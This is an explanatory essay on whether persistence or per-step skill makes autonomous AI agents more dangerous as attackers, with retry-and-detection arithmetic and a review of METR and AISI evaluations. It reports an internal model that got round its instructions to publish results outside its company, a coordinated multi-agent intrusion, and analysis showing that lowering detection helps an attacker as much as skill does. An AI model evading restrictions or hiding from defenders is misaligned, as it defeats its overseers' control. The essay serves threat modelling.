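# Persistence as a risk factor in autonomous AI agents, separate from skill

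## What is persistence, and how does it differ from skill at each step?

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The model reads its situation, uses a tool to take an action (such as running a command or opening a web page), reads the result and repeats. Persistence is an agent's capacity to keep pursuing one goal through that loop for hours, days or weeks. An agent can do harm because each of its actions is skilful or because it keeps going. It is hard to tell whether persistence changes the danger more than skill does, partly because models that have one tend to have the other.

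Suppose two people want to break into the same company's network. One is an expert who tries a single clever approach, fails and moves on to another target. The other is mediocre, but comes back every evening for four months, keeps notes on what failed, and starts again whenever the company blocks a way in. It isn't obvious which of them the company should fear more, and that depends a good deal on whether anyone notices the evening attempts.

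The expert has per-step skill, which is the chance that a single action or attempt succeeds in a fixed situation. Suppose an agent writes a working script nine times in ten when it starts fresh, but only six times in ten after two days of clutter and dead ends. Its skill from a fresh start is still nine in ten. The drop reflects how well it holds up over a long run, which is part of persistence. Persistence describes a whole campaign, meaning all the attempts one attacker makes towards one goal, including the failures.

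The distinction between persistence and skill matters for threat models, which describe who might do harm, what they want, what they can do and what stands in their way. People writing a threat model can easily take for granted that attackers will get bored, lose track of what they were doing or find an easier victim. A tireless agent would make that assumption false even if it were no better at hacking than the people it replaced.

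### Endurance, memory and resumption

Persistence has three components, and an agent can have one without the others.

Endurance means staying coherent. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, defines coherence as acting consistently with a single evolving picture of the goal and the plan, without drifting, forgetting earlier commitments or contradicting oneself. This is difficult for language models because a model can attend to only so much text at once (its context window), and its recall gets less accurate as the window fills up, an effect that Anthropic and others call context rot.

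Memory means carrying lessons forward, especially about what failed. Chen and colleagues point out that a system with a huge context window can still start every session with no memory of earlier ones. Notes kept outside the window can preserve those lessons instead. When Claude, Anthropic's model, played a Pokémon game over thousands of steps, it wrote down which attacks worked against which opponents, then read its notes after each reset and continued playing.

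Resumption means acting again after a setback. Its opposite is the stop response, a reply in which the agent takes no action and declares the task finished or impossible. Kang, Gwon and Park (2026) found in *Stopping Is Not the Limit* that agents often gave this response with plenty of their allowance left.

Agents can have some of these components and lack others. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a benchmark in which agents try to survive in a simulated world, one model had 468 siting commands rejected for choosing an invalid site before 7 went through. It kept resuming but had very little memory. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) reports that in hacking exercises, some agents gave up too early, while others repeated the same failing commands or started over several times. Most of the progress came in the first 20 steps. The agents also rarely saved intermediate results, although the machine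 kept everything between steps, so they redid work they had already done. If an agent like that ran for a month, it would mostly repeat its attempts from the first day.

None of the three components requires a wish to survive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats persistence as a separate risk dimension and notes that it can come from ordinary design choices such as stored memory and scheduled runs.

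### What comes from the model, the harness and the budget

A language model on its own produces one reply. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools, stores its history and determines when a run ends. Some of an agent's apparent determination comes from this software.

Whether an agent resumes work after a failure depends partly on mechanisms an engineer can supply and partly on how the model tends to respond to failure. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a system that keeps a log of everything that has happened in a session, separate from the harness. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and continues from the last event, and the model plays no part in that recovery. If the machine on which the agent runs its code dies, the harness passes the failure to the model as an error message, and whether the agent tries again depends on the model.

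Endurance also depends on both the harness and the model. When a history grows too long, the harness can apply context compaction, replacing the history with a summary so that the agent can continue. How well this works depends on the summary and the model. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up early as it neared what it took to be its context limit. Compaction alone did not fix this, so engineers had the harness wipe the context and start a fresh agent with a handover note. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer wrapped up early, so the model could persist without the wipes. Training can also target endurance directly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them for this produced a model that stayed within its instructions for longer.

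How long an agent can work on a task also depends on its inference budget, the amount of computation the operator will pay for, counted in tokens (fragments of words) or turns. A small budget can hide what an agent is able to do. On a set of narrow hacking tasks, AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found that agents solved around 8% of the tasks only when the budget was at least 10 million tokens, and some of these took as many as 50 million. But extra spending can buy things other than duration. When an Anthropic engineer had Claude build a game-making program, a harness with separate planning and checking agents cost over 20 times as much as a single agent working alone. The costlier version produced a playable game, but part of that success came from the planning and checking agents.

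Chen and colleagues say that one of the field's main unsolved measurement problems is determining how much of an agent's persistence comes from the model and how much from the harness. This complicates threat assessment, because an attacker who cannot improve the model can still write a better harness or pay for a longer run. A test with one harness and one budget is therefore closer to a lower bound on persistence than a measurement of it.

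### Footholds, speed and copies

Security professionals already use the word "persistence", for something else. MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, applies it to the techniques by which intruders keep their access to a system through restarts, changed passwords and other interruptions. The plainer word for that access is a foothold. An agent can try for months from outside without ever gaining one. Conversely, a dormant program on a forgotten server can preserve a foothold for a year while nobody pursues anything with it. (Researchers on AI agents have stretched the word further still. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) separates six senses of it, among them credentials that outlive the task for which someone issued them.)

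The term "advanced persistent threat", or APT, comes closer to this sense of persistence. It refers to a well-resourced group, usually backed by a state, that pursues chosen targets over months or years. The *advanced persistent threat* entry from NIST, the US standards institute, describes an adversary that pursues its objectives repeatedly over an extended period, adapts to defenders' resistance, and is determined to keep up the effort. That is close to endurance, memory and resumption. But the definition also requires sophisticated expertise and significant resources. Because the label combines skill and persistence, the record of APTs can't by itself show which of them accounts for the results.

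Persistence also differs from speed, as human attackers show. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarised the 2025 investigations of Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. Criminal groups had optimised for speed, and the median time between one gang's break-in and its hand-off of the access to another fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Espionage groups had instead optimised for staying undetected. This is usually measured by dwell time, the time between an intruder's first access and its discovery. The median was 14 days across all cases but 122 days for espionage. Dwell time reached nearly 400 days in intrusions that used BRICKSTORM, an espionage tool.

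Dwell time is at best a rough proxy for persistence. It is measured only from when the intruder gets in, so it leaves out any months of earlier failed attempts, and a long dwell time may mean only that nobody was looking. Elapsed time is even less informative for AI agents, since a fast agent can make in an afternoon a series of attempts that would take a person weeks. An agent's speed determines how many attempts it can make in an hour, while its persistence determines whether it keeps trying after that and whether it uses what went wrong in earlier attempts.

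Finally, running many copies of an agent differs from running one for a long time. A thousand agents that each try once and quit make a thousand attempts, but no attempt builds on an earlier one. The distinction is less clear when copies share what they learn, as they did in the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents exchanged notes on a message board, some of them running on what OpenAI termed a "highly-persistent internal model". Because the notes remained after individual agents stopped, it makes more sense to ask about the persistence of the campaign than of any single agent.

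Running for a long time does not in itself make a process dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that a long-running process can be tightly constrained, and that a single brief action can have lasting consequences.

### A separate factor, or a by-product of skill?

On one view, persistence is a separate factor that lets ordinary skill succeed where it otherwise would not. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) states this view most directly. OpenAI's earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they hit a restriction in their working environment. A newer internal model, designed to work alone for very long periods, often kept trying. In one internal test, it spent an hour finding a way to publish results outside the company, against its instructions. Earlier models gave up on that part of the task, which OpenAI attributes to their being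 less persistent.

That may well be right, but the comparison changes both persistence and skill. The newer model had also disproved a well-known conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, so it was unusually skilled. An earlier model might have searched for a week and found nothing.

The rival view is that persistence is mostly a by-product of skill, because an agent that errs less lasts longer. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, set out the arithmetic. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and any single error ruins the task, its chance of getting through t steps is p multiplied by itself t times, or pᵗ. Set that equal to a success rate s, solve for t, and the length of task the model can manage is

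H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing about 693 steps. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would barely show up on a short test, therefore lets the model complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate. On this view, no separate trait is needed to explain why newer models have a longer time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate).

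Sinha and colleagues state that the formula assumes that accuracy stays constant from step to step and that the model never corrects a mistake. The assumption about mistakes fits a long calculation much better than it fits an attacker, who can often fail fifty times and lose only time. The assumption of constant accuracy was false in their own experiments. They gave models the easy task of looking up numbers in a list and keeping a running total, with the plan supplied. Almost all the models got the first step right nearly every time, yet the overall accuracy of even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 steps. With a constant 99% accuracy at each step, it would have taken 69 steps to fall that far.

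Models that are right "nearly every time" may still differ in accuracy, since 99% and 99.9% look much the same on a chart. A further experiment avoided this problem by testing the same models at the same late step and changing only how many past errors appeared in the history they were shown. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the models made. This happened in larger models too, but largely not in models that reason at length before answering. At least in models without such reasoning, then, accuracy on a fresh step did not capture endurance. For today's reasoning models, the view that endurance is a by-product of accuracy at each step has a stronger case than these 2025 results suggest.

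If persistence comes with skill, short tests of skill will give adequate warning of dangerous agents. If it does not, a model could look harmless in a short test but become a serious threat over a long run, and a developer could create that threat by training the model not to quit.

Two kinds of experiment would help to separate the views. The first varies persistence while holding skill fixed, by changing only a single model's budget, its memory or the rule for ending a run. If the model succeeds about as often as before, the view that persistence is a separate factor becomes hard to defend. The second varies skill while holding persistence fixed, by giving weaker and stronger models the same opportunity to keep trying. If the stronger model still does much better, persistence can't be the main factor.

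AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* comes close to doing both. It covers seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two simulated attacks: a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59%, with no particular technical ability needed from the operator. But at any fixed budget, each generation of models also beat the one before. Both factors evidently matter, and their effects aren't simply additive. In separate tests with the security company Irregular, AISI found that newer models gained more from a large budget than older ones did, which is roughly what the by-product view would predict.

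A budget only sets an upper limit, which complicates these results. A model that gives a stop response early leaves the rest unused, so two models with equal budgets may differ greatly in persistence. A cleaner test would compare two models with the same scores on short tasks, only one of which was trained for long tasks. It would report how much of the budget each model used and how often each ended its run with a stop response.

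## How do skill, retries and the risk of detection combine?

Some of the interaction between skill and persistence is arithmetic. Suppose an attack has 30 steps, about as many as AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, and each step must succeed before the next can begin. Let p be the attacker's per-step skill. In real attacks, some steps are trivial and the attacker can often get around a hard one, but this simplified model can show how much skill and persistence each contribute.

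### One try per step

If attackers get only one try at each step, only very skilled ones are worth worrying about. The chance of finishing all 30 steps is p³⁰, where p is the chance of passing each one. An expert who passes each step 99% of the time finishes 74% of the time, and one who passes 95% of the time finishes 21% of the time. A mediocre attacker with a 50% chance at each step would finish about once in a billion campaigns.

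An attacker's chance of finishing depends only on the steps that can go wrong, and there may be fewer of those than there are steps in the run. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) argues that errors in long generated texts are concentrated, because only 5–10% of tokens really depend on distant context. If the same were true of attacks and only three of the 30 steps could go wrong, an attacker who passed each of those three 60% of the time would finish 22% of the time, about as often as one who passes each of 30 steps 95% of the time.

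### Retries that nobody notices

Now let the attacker try again whenever a step fails, at no cost and no risk. With r tries per step, it gets stuck only if all r of them fail, so its chance of finishing n steps is

(1 − (1 − p)ʳ)ⁿ

With ten tries at each step, the mediocre attacker gets stuck at a given step only once in 1,024 times and finishes the attack 97% of the time. An expert who tries each step once finishes 74% of the time, and the mediocre attacker can beat that with seven tries per step (79%). A second try at each step raises the expert's success rate to 99.7%, but retries can add at most 26 percentage points for the expert, compared with almost 100 for the mediocre attacker.

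A less skilled attacker needs more tries. An attacker with a 10% chance of success on each try has only a few-in-a-million chance of finishing the attack with ten tries per step, but an 86% chance with 50. A step takes 1/p tries on average, where p is the chance that a try succeeds, so the whole attack takes the expert about 30 tries, the mediocre attacker 60 and the 10% attacker 300.

Extra tries make a bigger difference if the attacker has one pool of them to use wherever it gets stuck. With 40 tries in total, the mediocre attacker finishes about once in a thousand campaigns. With 60 it finishes 55% of the time, and with 80, 99%. An agent that would look harmless because it gave up after 40 tries would almost always succeed if it kept going to 80, with no more skill.

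### Retries that someone might notice

Failed attempts can leave traces, such as rejected passwords or crashed programs. Let the detection chance d be the probability that the defender notices a given failed attempt and ends the campaign. Suppose the agent can retry without limit, and let q be the chance that it passes a step before the defender ends the campaign.

There are two ways to pass. The first try may work, with probability p. Or it may fail (probability 1 − p) and go unnoticed (probability 1 − d), which puts the attacker back where it started, with the same chance q as before. So

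q = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)q

Moving the q terms to one side gives q(p + (1 − p)d) = p, and therefore

q = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

The chance of finishing the attack is q³⁰. If d is 0, q equals 1, and an agent that keeps retrying always finishes eventually. If d is 1, q equals p, as in the one-try case.

| Chance of passing a step on one try | One try per step | Ten tries per step, no detection | Unlimited tries, d = 1% | Unlimited tries, d = 5% | Unlimited tries, d = 20% |
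|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 74% | over 99.9% | 99.7% | 98% | 94% |
| 95% | 21% | over 99.9% | 98% | 92% | 73% |
| 50% | 1 in a billion | 97% | 74% | 23% | 0.4% |
| 10% | practically zero | under 0.01% | 8% | under 0.01% | practically zero |

The value of persistence depends on how often the defender notices failures. When the defender notices one failure in 20, the mediocre attacker finishes 23% of the time and the expert 98%. When the defender notices one in 100, the mediocre attacker finishes 74% of the time, as often as the expert does with a single try.

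Rewriting the formula as q = 1 / (1 + d(1 − p)/p) shows why this happens. The fraction (1 − p)/p is the average number of failures before a step succeeds when nobody intervenes. Over 30 steps, that comes to 30 failures for the mediocre attacker and 0.3 for the expert. Because q depends on the number of failures multiplied by d, the chance that each one gives the attacker away, halving d helps exactly as much as halving the number of failures. An attacker who can't become more skilled can therefore do equally well by becoming harder to detect.

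The assumption that only failed actions risk detection may be wrong. If successful actions carry the same 5% risk, the expert's chance of finishing falls from 98% to 21% and the mediocre attacker's from 23% to 5%. The expert is still about four times as likely to finish, but skill no longer makes the attack safe.

The other assumption is that detection ends the campaign. A defender may only manage to throw the intruder out, and a state-backed group beyond the reach of the police can then start again from the first step. Ten such fresh starts, each with a 23% chance, would succeed at least once 93% of the time. (This assumes that the defender learns nothing from the first nine.)

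### Failures that repeat, and steps that never work

The 97% figure for ten undetected tries depends on the tries being independent, and often they aren't. If a try fails because the attacker has misunderstood how the target works, the next will probably fail for the same reason.

AI agents show this pattern. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's time-horizon tests, in which each model usually attempts a task eight times. In 83% of cases, a model's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed. If the attempts had been independent, this would have happened in about 60% of cases.

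Suppose the mediocre attacker's 50% is only an average, and its true chance at any particular step is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. With ten tries per step, it then gets past a step ten times in eleven and finishes the attack 6% of the time instead of 97%. To get back to 97%, it would need 1,023 tries per step. Milder correlation between tries reduces its chances less. In March 2026, METR tried out an analysis in which a model's true success rate on a task varies moderately around the predicted rate. With the same amount of variation here, the mediocre attacker would have a 69% chance of finishing the attack. METR chose that amount as a plausible value rather than measuring it, so the true penalty could be larger or smaller.

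Correlation between attempts makes the chance of success rise more slowly, with each extra try adding less than the one before. Impossible steps also limit that chance. If each step in a 30-step attack has an independent 1% chance of being impossible for the attacker, retries cannot raise the chance of finishing above 74% unless the attacker can find another route.

Claude Opus 4.5 never succeeded at three of METR's public tasks. Its successor, Opus 4.6, solved one of them every time and another 83% of the time, but never solved the third. Greater skill evidently made the difference on two tasks where retries hadn't. It is less clear whether those two were impossible for the older model, because an agent with a 30% chance of success per try would still fail eight times in a row about once in 17.

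### The price of an attempt, and what it teaches

Attempts also cost money. If each one costs the same, the mediocre attacker pays about twice as much as the expert for a completed attack, which may be a small handicap when computation is cheap. Cost matters more in deciding when to stop. An attacker who knows that its chance is 50% learns nothing from a failure, so if the first try was worth the price, the hundredth is too. An attacker who doesn't know its chance should grow more pessimistic with each failure. In the example where the chance could be anything from 0 to 100%, after 98 straight failures at a step the next try has only a 1% chance of working. With a limited budget, the curve ends where another try is no longer worth its price, and an agent that quits there may be right to do so.

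Learning from failures has the opposite effect and makes the curve steeper. If each failure at a step halves the attacker's chance of failing on the next try, from 50% to 25% and so on, the mediocre attacker facing a 5% detection chance finishes 38% of the time instead of 23%. Lessons that carry over to later steps help more. If the first ten steps taught the attacker enough to raise p to 90% for the remaining 20, it would finish 55% of the time.

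Limited evidence suggests that agents learn in this way. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined runs in which an agent had recovered from one error and later made another. Agents recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of later errors of a different type. The agents may have learned from the first recovery, or some types of error may just be easier to fix.

In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) froze agents that had just saved a wrong value and let another model take over. The new model got 66% of the next few targets right when it received a truthful note that identified the mistake and supplied the right value, compared with 51% when it received an uninformative note. When they altered the history to look as if the agent had saved the right value all along, while the wrong one was still in place,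 the share fell from 50% to 44%. The truthful note contained the answer, which a failed break-in rarely provides, so the gain is better evidence that accurate records help than that agents learn from failure.

### The case for skill

Sinha and colleagues give reasons to doubt that retries can substitute for skill as easily as they have so far seemed to. By their formula, a model that gets each step right with probability p can complete a task of ln(s)/ln(p) steps with success rate s. When p is close to 1 and s is 50%, the number of steps is about 0.69 divided by the error rate per step. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length of task the model can manage, no matter how small the error rate already is.

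For the 30-step attack with one try per step, an attacker needs a 97.7% success rate at each step to finish half the time and 99.65% to finish nine times in ten. Sinha and colleagues also show that smaller and smaller improvements in the per-step success rate are enough to sustain the exponential growth in time horizons that METR observed, a doubling every seven months. So a developer could make long attacks far more likely to succeed without training for persistence.

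When failures can be detected, an attacker with a higher success rate per step benefits both by passing more steps on the first try and by leaving fewer failures to notice. At a 5% detection chance, raising the success rate per step from 50% to 95% increases the chance of finishing from 23% to 92%.

The formula assumes that p is constant, but it varied in the running-total experiment. The models did the lookups and the additions almost perfectly when given either job alone, but struggled when they had to do both while keeping the total up to date. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than small ones, even though the task needed no outside knowledge or planning.

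Accuracy fell over successive turns, partly because errors in the history made further errors more likely, an effect that Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suggest that training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and that a text full of mistakes is most likely to continue with another mistake. Length alone did little to reduce the accuracy of the largest models, which were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no errors.

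Self-conditioning makes persistence less effective for an attacker, because an agent's failed attempts normally stay in its history. Suppose each failure cuts the chance of success on the next try by a tenth, and that the chance resets at each new step. With ten undetected tries per step, the mediocre attacker would then have a 59% chance of completing the whole attack, compared with 97% without self-conditioning.

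In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) measured how earlier failures affect an agent's success, using Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. The model succeeded in 40% of runs with no failed actions, but in only 7% of runs where failures and error messages filled at least 40% of the history. Most of that gap probably exists because hard tasks cause both failed actions and failed runs. To isolate the effect of the failures themselves, Wang and colleagues restarted unfinished runs from identical situations and inserted one to three failed actions into the history. This lowered success by 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more than inserting neutral text of the same length did, which is much too small a penalty to make retrying pointless.

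Reasoning models may avoid self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. The Qwen3 reasoning models avoided it in the experiment by Sinha and colleagues. However, *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports that reasoning models, though much more accurate overall, also lack resilience to their earlier mistakes. That result is based on a correlation between earlier and later errors, which a hard problem could produce without self-conditioning. The Qwen3 experiment is better evidence, although it covers only one family of models on one artificial task.

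Reasoning also helped in a way that repetition did not. Even very large models failed to add more than about six numbers in one go without reasoning, while GPT-5 managed 2,176 with it and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. When Sinha and colleagues used a similar amount of computation to generate many parallel answers from a model that wasn't reasoning, and took the most common one, accuracy barely improved. This is evidence that skill matters, but it applies only partly to hacking. Majority voting doesn't show which answer is right, whereas an attacker can often see at once whether a password has worked and needs only one success.

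An engineer can also keep a model's earlier mistakes from harming its later work. In the running-total task, showing a model only its most recent turns reduced self-conditioning, while asking it to check its own earlier work gave mixed results. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports on 100-turn dialogues in which a model had to track a changing situation. With the full history, accuracy collapsed within about 20 turns. It held up when the experimenters replaced the history with a summary that a separate program had checked. An attacker won't usually have a checked summary of the target's network, so its notes may preserve its earlier mistakes.

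*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) offers a more realistic model than one in which any error is fatal. In its model, an agent is either on track, working from a mistake it could still correct, or unable to recover. Long-run survival depends mainly on how often the agent notices its mistakes and recovers. That ability is hard to classify as skill or persistence alone, because noticing an error takes skill and correcting it requires the agent to continue after a setback.

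### Does the chance of failure change as a task goes on?

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied the same compounding to METR's data, measuring tasks in minutes of human working time instead of steps. If an agent has the same chance of failing (its hazard rate) in every minute of a task, its success rate halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. This amount is the agent's half-life, which equals its 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The horizon for 80% success should be about a third of the horizon for 50%, and the one for 99% about a seventieth.

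A constant hazard fit the agents' results fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR's estimate was 15. Ord took this as a hint that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them can fail the whole task, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. Human success rates declined more slowly. Humans succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours, where a constant hazard would predict 6%.

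*Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (Ord, February 2026) dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, whose extra parameter, k, lets the hazard fall during a task (k below 1) or rise (k above 1). k was below 1 for every model, at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. The difference matters most for long tasks. On a task four times as long as its 50% horizon, an agent would succeed 6% of the time with a constant hazard and 20% of the time with k at 0.6. If that is right, an agent that has survived the first hour has a better chance of surviving the second than it had of surviving the first, and p³⁰ underestimates endurance.

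Tests that follow agents step by step don't show such a decline. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine older models on artificial tasks of different lengths. A constant error rate fit best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, but in the longer runs accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) describes a model that succeeded on 76% of short tasks and only 22% of tasks about four times as long, where a constant error rate predicts 33%. But the average across the ten models tested fell from 76% to 51%, less than a constant rate predicts.

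Zhao proved that curves like METR's, which underlie the claim of a falling hazard, are equally compatible with a constant or a rising one. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy for an agent and half are hard, with a constant hazard within each task. The agent completes almost none of the long, hard tasks but still completes some of the long, easy ones. Success therefore falls more slowly with length than a single constant hazard would predict, and the hazard seems to decline although it never changes within any task. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

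Agreement between repeated runs shows how much tasks vary in difficulty. After allowing for this variation, Zhao found no evidence of a falling hazard. In METR's older data, the five strongest models all showed signs of a rising hazard. In the newer data, so did three of the five models that Zhao could test in the same way.

Even this assumes that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short task. Zhao tested the assumption by giving Qwen3-8B chains of simple calculations that were either 24 or 48 steps long, with the same first 24 steps. The model got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers that accompanied the longer task. An estimate of p from short tasks would have been too high for this model, and raising it to the 30th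 power would have magnified the error.

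## Do long-horizon benchmarks measure persistence or skill?

The best-known test of AI agents on long tasks comes from METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models and uses the test to estimate their time horizons. A time horizon of 12 hours means that an agent has an even chance of completing work that would take a skilled person 12 hours, not that the agent can keep working for 12 hours. Completing such work may depend more on skill than on persistence.

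### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, and times them, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which one slow person distorts less than an ordinary average. (The geometric mean of 2 hours and 8 hours is 4 hours, while the ordinary average is 5.) About four people typically attempt each task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no usable times for 29% of tasks and relied on an expert's estimate.

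Next, an agent attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success, p, from the length of the task in human time, t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The fit finds the values of h and β that best match the agent's results. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β).

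If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, roughly the curve METR obtained for Claude Opus 4.6, the agent has a 40% chance of completing a task that takes a person 24 hours. Its 80% horizon is only about 70 minutes.

The curve has to fit short and long tasks at once, so failures on short tasks can raise the estimated 50% horizon. METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this made its record strictly better, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled. The original failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, and a flatter curve predicts more success on very long tasks.

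### Why a time horizon is not a running time

The calculation doesn't include the time the agent spends on a task. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. They often write a program in one go where a person would write, test and rewrite it, and they need to look up less.

More skill can therefore lengthen an agent's time horizon while reducing the persistence it needs. If a new model already knows a software library that its predecessor had to spend a hundred steps exploring, it may pass a longer task in fewer steps. Chen and colleagues instead define a task's horizon as the number of decisions or actions it requires in sequence. Human working time is only a proxy for that number, which is closer to what tests endurance.

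METR tries to exclude tasks that are long only because there is a lot to do. It would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. That requires endurance and memory within a run. But by the same rule, trying ten thousand passwords would count as a very short task, although tireless repetition is one of the main dangers of a persistent attacker.

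The test gives even less information about memory between attempts. METR runs an agent on each task six times, but the runs are independent, so the agent can't learn from earlier failures. The test also gives the same score to an agent that quits after ten minutes, one that keeps repeating the same steps, and one that works well until it reaches a step it can't do. METR does check whether agents had enough tokens, which helps rule out failures caused by running out of them.

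### From a few hours to a working week

The seven-month doubling time came from METR's first suite of 170 tasks, described in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to new testing software and a suite of 228 tasks, 31 of which took people at least 8 hours. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed.

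Within months, the new suite was also becoming too easy for the models. Lee (2026) reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate to 8 hours or 20. The longest tasks took people about 30 hours, and timing people on longer ones is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and METR would have to find someone willing to take a month off to do it.

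The old suite reached its limit with an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In March 2026, METR estimated the model's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long. When METR published the estimate in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR published an extended version of its task suite in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added more open-ended tasks and some that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the old suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing the technology news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*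 that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In April, Lee had expected models to reach week-long tasks in 2027 if horizons kept doubling every six or seven months.

The trend in time horizons is better established than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data without treating the human times as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less stable. A systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. It is therefore safe to base a threat model on agents handling far longer tasks than they could a year ago, but not on their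 being able to carry out a one-week intrusion and unable to carry out a two-week one.

### Does length itself defeat agents?

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, METR suggested that agents had more trouble stringing together long sequences of actions than with the knowledge or skill needed for single steps. It offered this as an explanation of why models that excelled in exams were still poor at whole projects. If this were still the main explanation, the time horizon would largely measure endurance.

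METR's results for GPT-5 cast doubt on the idea that task length alone wears agents down. GPT-5's time horizon, the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time, was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If length alone wore the agent down, its success rate should have been near 50% on most of these tasks. Something else about each task mattered more, perhaps a hard step or a missing piece of knowledge, though some tasks may also require the agent to keep track of much more than others of the same length.

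Nguyen and Fithian found further evidence that a task's length does not fully explain its difficulty for AI. They used the results of 26 models to estimate how difficult each task is for AI, and compared this with how long it takes people. Difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily with each doubling of length. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

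An agent whose performance declined with every extra minute should have done noticeably worse on the 30-minute tasks. Half an hour of human work may involve too few steps to affect a model, or the suite's tasks of that length may be unusually easy. The steady rise beyond 30 minutes doesn't show whether length or difficulty is responsible, because longer tasks tend to have harder steps as well as more of them. Separating the two requires tasks that get longer without any step getting harder, like the running totals and chains of simple calculations in Sinha and Zhao's experiments. METR's tasks are much more realistic, but they don't allow that comparison.

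Time horizons are much shorter on real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on METR's measure with data from OpenAI and Google on how their models perform on internal research tasks. He used a broader index of AI capability to extrapolate METR's trend, and forecast an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. That was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

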